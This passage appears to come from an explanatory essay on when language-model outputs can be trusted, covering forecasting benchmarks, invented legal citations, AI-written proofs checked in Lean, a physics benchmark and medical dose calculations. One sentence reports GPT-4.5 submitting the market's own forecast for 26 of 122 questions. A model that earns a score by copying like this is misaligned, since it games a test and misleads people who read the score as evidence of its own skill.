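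In April 2026 the superforecasters still had a clear lead on market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* puts their Brier score there at about 0.039 and the best AI system's at 0.059. ForecastBench now converts these scores to an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Epoch AI explains that a score of 100 on this scale is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. A forecaster who always assigned an 80% probability to the outcome that occurred would have a Brier score of 0.04 and an index of 80. On market questions, the superforecasters' index was 80.3 and the best AI system's was 75.8.

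By July the gap had nearly closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no named AI system had done before. The superforecasters still ranked first overall in a July comparison by Lightning Rod, a company that builds forecasting models. Their index score was 69.3, compared with 67.7 for the company's own Foresight-v3, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.094 and 0.104.

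The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, and the institute uses statistics to estimate how they would compare today. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human scores stay fixed. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself says the estimate grows less reliable with time.

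A contest on the forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem by comparing current bots with current professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20.03 points. (These points don't convert to Brier scores.) In the summer 2026 contest, four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the ten best, losing to the professionals by 12.08 points.

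Results like these have changed some sceptics' minds. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, judges that the models are now close.

So the reply carries over well to forecasting, although the leading systems do more than ask a model for a number. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, discards what is irrelevant, combines forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. Some scores also partly reflect human judgment. When GPT-4.5 was given the market's forecasts along with the questions, it submitted exactly the market's figure for 26 of 122 questions, and a good score earned by copying isn't evidence of the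 model's own skill.

Success at forecasting is only indirect evidence of reliability in medicine. Every question on ForecastBench has a rule for deciding the answer, but many patients never get a definite diagnosis. A prediction about a patient may also decide whether the patient gets treated, whereas a forecast of an interest rate rarely changes the rate.

### Legal citations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier rulings. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts how two lawyers in New York filed a brief in 2023 full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and sanctioned them.

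Probable answers are useful in diagnosis, where a disease with a 60% probability belongs on the list of candidates, but a lawyer shouldn't cite a case that has only a 60% probability of existing. Models invent cases for much the same reason that they invent strangers' birthdays, and even a low error rate is too high for a legal brief. If 98% of a model's citations are real and its errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one fake.

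Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material in legal filings. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks adds that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The number of recorded cases is now falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the first 54 days of the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. Lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing others punished. The database can include only the fakes that courts noticed, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate for any legal research tool. That would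 also require knowing how many citations people took from the tool, including the correct ones.

Checking citations against a database largely solves the problem of made-up cases. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers a service that compares the citations in a brief with the more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it can't find. A flagged case may be real, because no collection is complete, but the lawyer knows which ones to look up. Developers can also connect an AI assistant to the collection, so that it retrieves a reference before writing instead of generating one from its parameters.

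The remaining errors are harder to find. A brief may cite a real ruling that doesn't support its point, and only a careful reader will notice. A later court may also have overturned the ruling, which a lawyer can check with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated each ruling. Hicks also describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up. Lawyers can't catch that mistake by looking up the citations in a database, because every case in such a brief may be real and relevant.

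Suppose a model writes 100 citations, of which four are invented and six are real but don't support the argument. A database search removes the invented citations but not the other six. A busy lawyer who sees that every remaining case exists may then read them less closely.

Estimating a client's chance of winning looks more like diagnosis, and court records include outcomes. But many disputes settle before a judge writes anything. A model trained on published rulings would learn from too many unusual disputes, just as one trained on medical case reports would learn from too many unusual cases.

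### Proofs that nobody had written

In mathematics, a line that usually comes next in similar proofs may be false in this one. Even a plus sign in place of a minus sign can turn an easy problem into a very hard one. Take a square grid of four numbers, with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below them. Mathematicians define two functions of the grid:

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

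For a larger grid, both functions add up one product for every way of picking one number from each row without using any column twice. The determinant gives half of these products a minus sign. A 20-by-20 grid has more than two billion billion such products, but a shortcut called Gaussian elimination finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

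In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no efficient method exists for computing the permanent. His conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that VP contains families of formulas that a computer can evaluate efficiently, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications grows no faster than some fixed power of the grid's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰. VNP includes everything in VP as well as the permanent.

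On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof by one of their models that the permanent is outside VP. Anthropic's model proved that the number of steps must be at least

2^(*k* × (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some constant *k* above zero. Any fixed power of *n* can be written in the same form, since *n*ᶜ = 2^(*c* × log *n*). As *n* grows, (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually overtakes any multiple of log *n*, so the permanent needs more steps than any fixed power allows. OpenAI's model proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports. For more than 40 years, the best bound anyone had proved for the permanent was only about *n*² × log *n*, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

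These proofs refute one strong version of the objection, that training on prediction limits a model to recombining text it has already seen. Nobody had proved VP ≠ VNP before, so no earlier text contained a proof. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thinks the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians previously had.

Aaronson notes that both proofs seem to end with diagonalization, one of the oldest methods in the field. A critic could say that they therefore still recombine old ideas, but human mathematicians also build proofs from earlier methods. If "recombining" covers any new argument with familiar parts, it doesn't distinguish models from experts. The word is ambiguous in the same way as "word statistics" in the argument from training.

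*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* includes a more useful distinction from Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics. An AI can solve an open problem by working through a very long argument, by connecting ideas from different fields, or by constructing a new body of theory. The post's example of connecting ideas is the unit distance problem, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The AI applied an idea from another subfield to it. People can test the claim that models can't yet construct new theories, unlike the claim that they only recombine existing ideas.

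The proofs don't show that pretraining alone is enough, because developers also use reinforcement learning on checked results. Mathematics is unusually well suited to that kind of training.

### Why the proofs still need checking

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error broke the argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it (Fortnow, *Open No More*, 2026), so someone who read only the released manuscripts would greatly overestimate its chance of solving the next problem.

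Later that month, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, published results on ten problems whose solutions the systems had not seen. The best system solved nine. GPT-6 Astra working alone solved seven, and every answer from a system built on the open model Kimi K3 contained major errors. The project deducted points for wrong answers to encourage systems to give no answer instead. Thirty experts met for two days to grade the results, so checking ordinary written proofs for errors takes a lot of expert time.

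Proof checkers such as Lean make proofs much easier to check. Lean is a programming language for mathematics. An author states the theorem and writes out every step in a strict notation, and a program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms or earlier steps. Fluent writing doesn't affect the result. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP came with about 73,000 lines of Lean.

A proof checker turns an unreliable source of proofs into a reliable one. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a problem, and the attempts are independent. Over 50 attempts, it has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once, and the checker will identify the correct proof. Without a checker, a mathematician would have 50 plausible manuscripts, about 45 of them wrong. A hospital that asked a model for 50 diagnoses of the same patient could find the most common answer, but it would have no program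 to confirm which diagnosis was correct.

Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one its author meant to prove. As 新智元 explains, the code might leave out a condition or define a term differently, so a person has to compare it with the intended theorem. This is much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are only a small part of the code.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

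Physicists often want an exact result but don't need a formal proof. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists for *TheoPhysEval*. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Most of the problems required adapting a known method to a new case, and each had a numerical answer that was easy to check and hard to guess.

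GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with internet access, at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 without it. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 in both conditions. Because offline scores were nearly as high, Chandra and colleagues infer that the models had memorised much of the physics literature. But the answers weren't in that literature, so the models also had to apply what they had memorised to new cases.

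Some of the mistakes are the kind that the objection predicts, where a model follows familiar text instead of the question. One problem asked about a space with four dimensions, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 used a published paper's formulas for five dimensions unchanged. On another problem, Opus found a relevant paper online and used the paper's starting values instead of those in the question. It avoided this mistake offline. The strongest models rarely made such mistakes.

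Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the experts rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected versions. A physicist can settle such a disagreement by redoing the calculation. In a diagnostic study, a model's correct answer may be marked wrong if the recorded diagnosis is mistaken, because nobody can go back and examine the patient.

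The test has limits. Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once, so a second run might give slightly different scores. Some experts had used AI to solve their own problems, so the answers could have leaked. In addition, someone had already decided what to calculate in each problem. Chandra and colleagues have the impression that current systems are poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to an easier one when the first is too hard. Doctors face a similar task when they decide what to ask a patient.

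### Doses and drug interactions

Medicine also includes tasks that need an exact answer. Consider a drug that the kidneys clear from the blood. Doctors often estimate how well the kidneys work with the Cockcroft–Gault formula:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Doctors use its level, along with the patient's age and weight, to estimate how quickly the kidneys clear it, and multiply the result by 0.85 for women. An 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL has an estimated clearance of about 28 ml per minute. If a drug's instructions halve the dose below 30, she should get half the usual dose. A model that left out the 0.85 would get 33 and recommend twice the correct dose.

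Language models working alone do make such mistakes. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier test of 48 medical calculations in which ChatGPT got about a third of its attempts wrong. The remedy is to have an ordinary program do the arithmetic. The model reads the patient's notes, picks the formula, extracts the age, weight and creatinine, and then explains the program's result. Astra could also write and run programs in the physics test, even when offline.

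Developers can prepare the program in advance or have the model write it on the spot. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), a model turns each published rule into computer code, and the developers test the code on eight examples before anyone uses it for a new patient. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver*, the model writes the code on the spot, so it could attempt all 55 calculators in the test, while a ready-made library covered only 22. The paper also cites evidence that ready-made tools are more accurate, so a hospital would probably want them for its most common calculations.

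In *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained three small models to write code for medical calculations and leave the arithmetic to another program. Their accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percentage points.

But the program can't correct a wrong input. If the model takes the woman's weight from an old note that says 68 kg, the program will correctly calculate a clearance of 32, and she will again get the full dose. The formula can also be out of date. Doctors have replaced an older estimate of kidney function that depended on the patient's race, and a program that still used it would give an outdated answer every time.

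Drug interactions need a table of rules instead of a formula, as in the division of labour that Anders proposes. If a patient takes eight drugs, there are 28 pairs, and a program can look up all of them each time the list changes. The language model turns the notes into that list, so it has to read the kind of abbreviations and drug names that the model in the Kenyan clinics sometimes misread. If it misses one of the eight drugs, the program will check only 21 of the 28 pairs, and the doctor will see no warning about the other seven.
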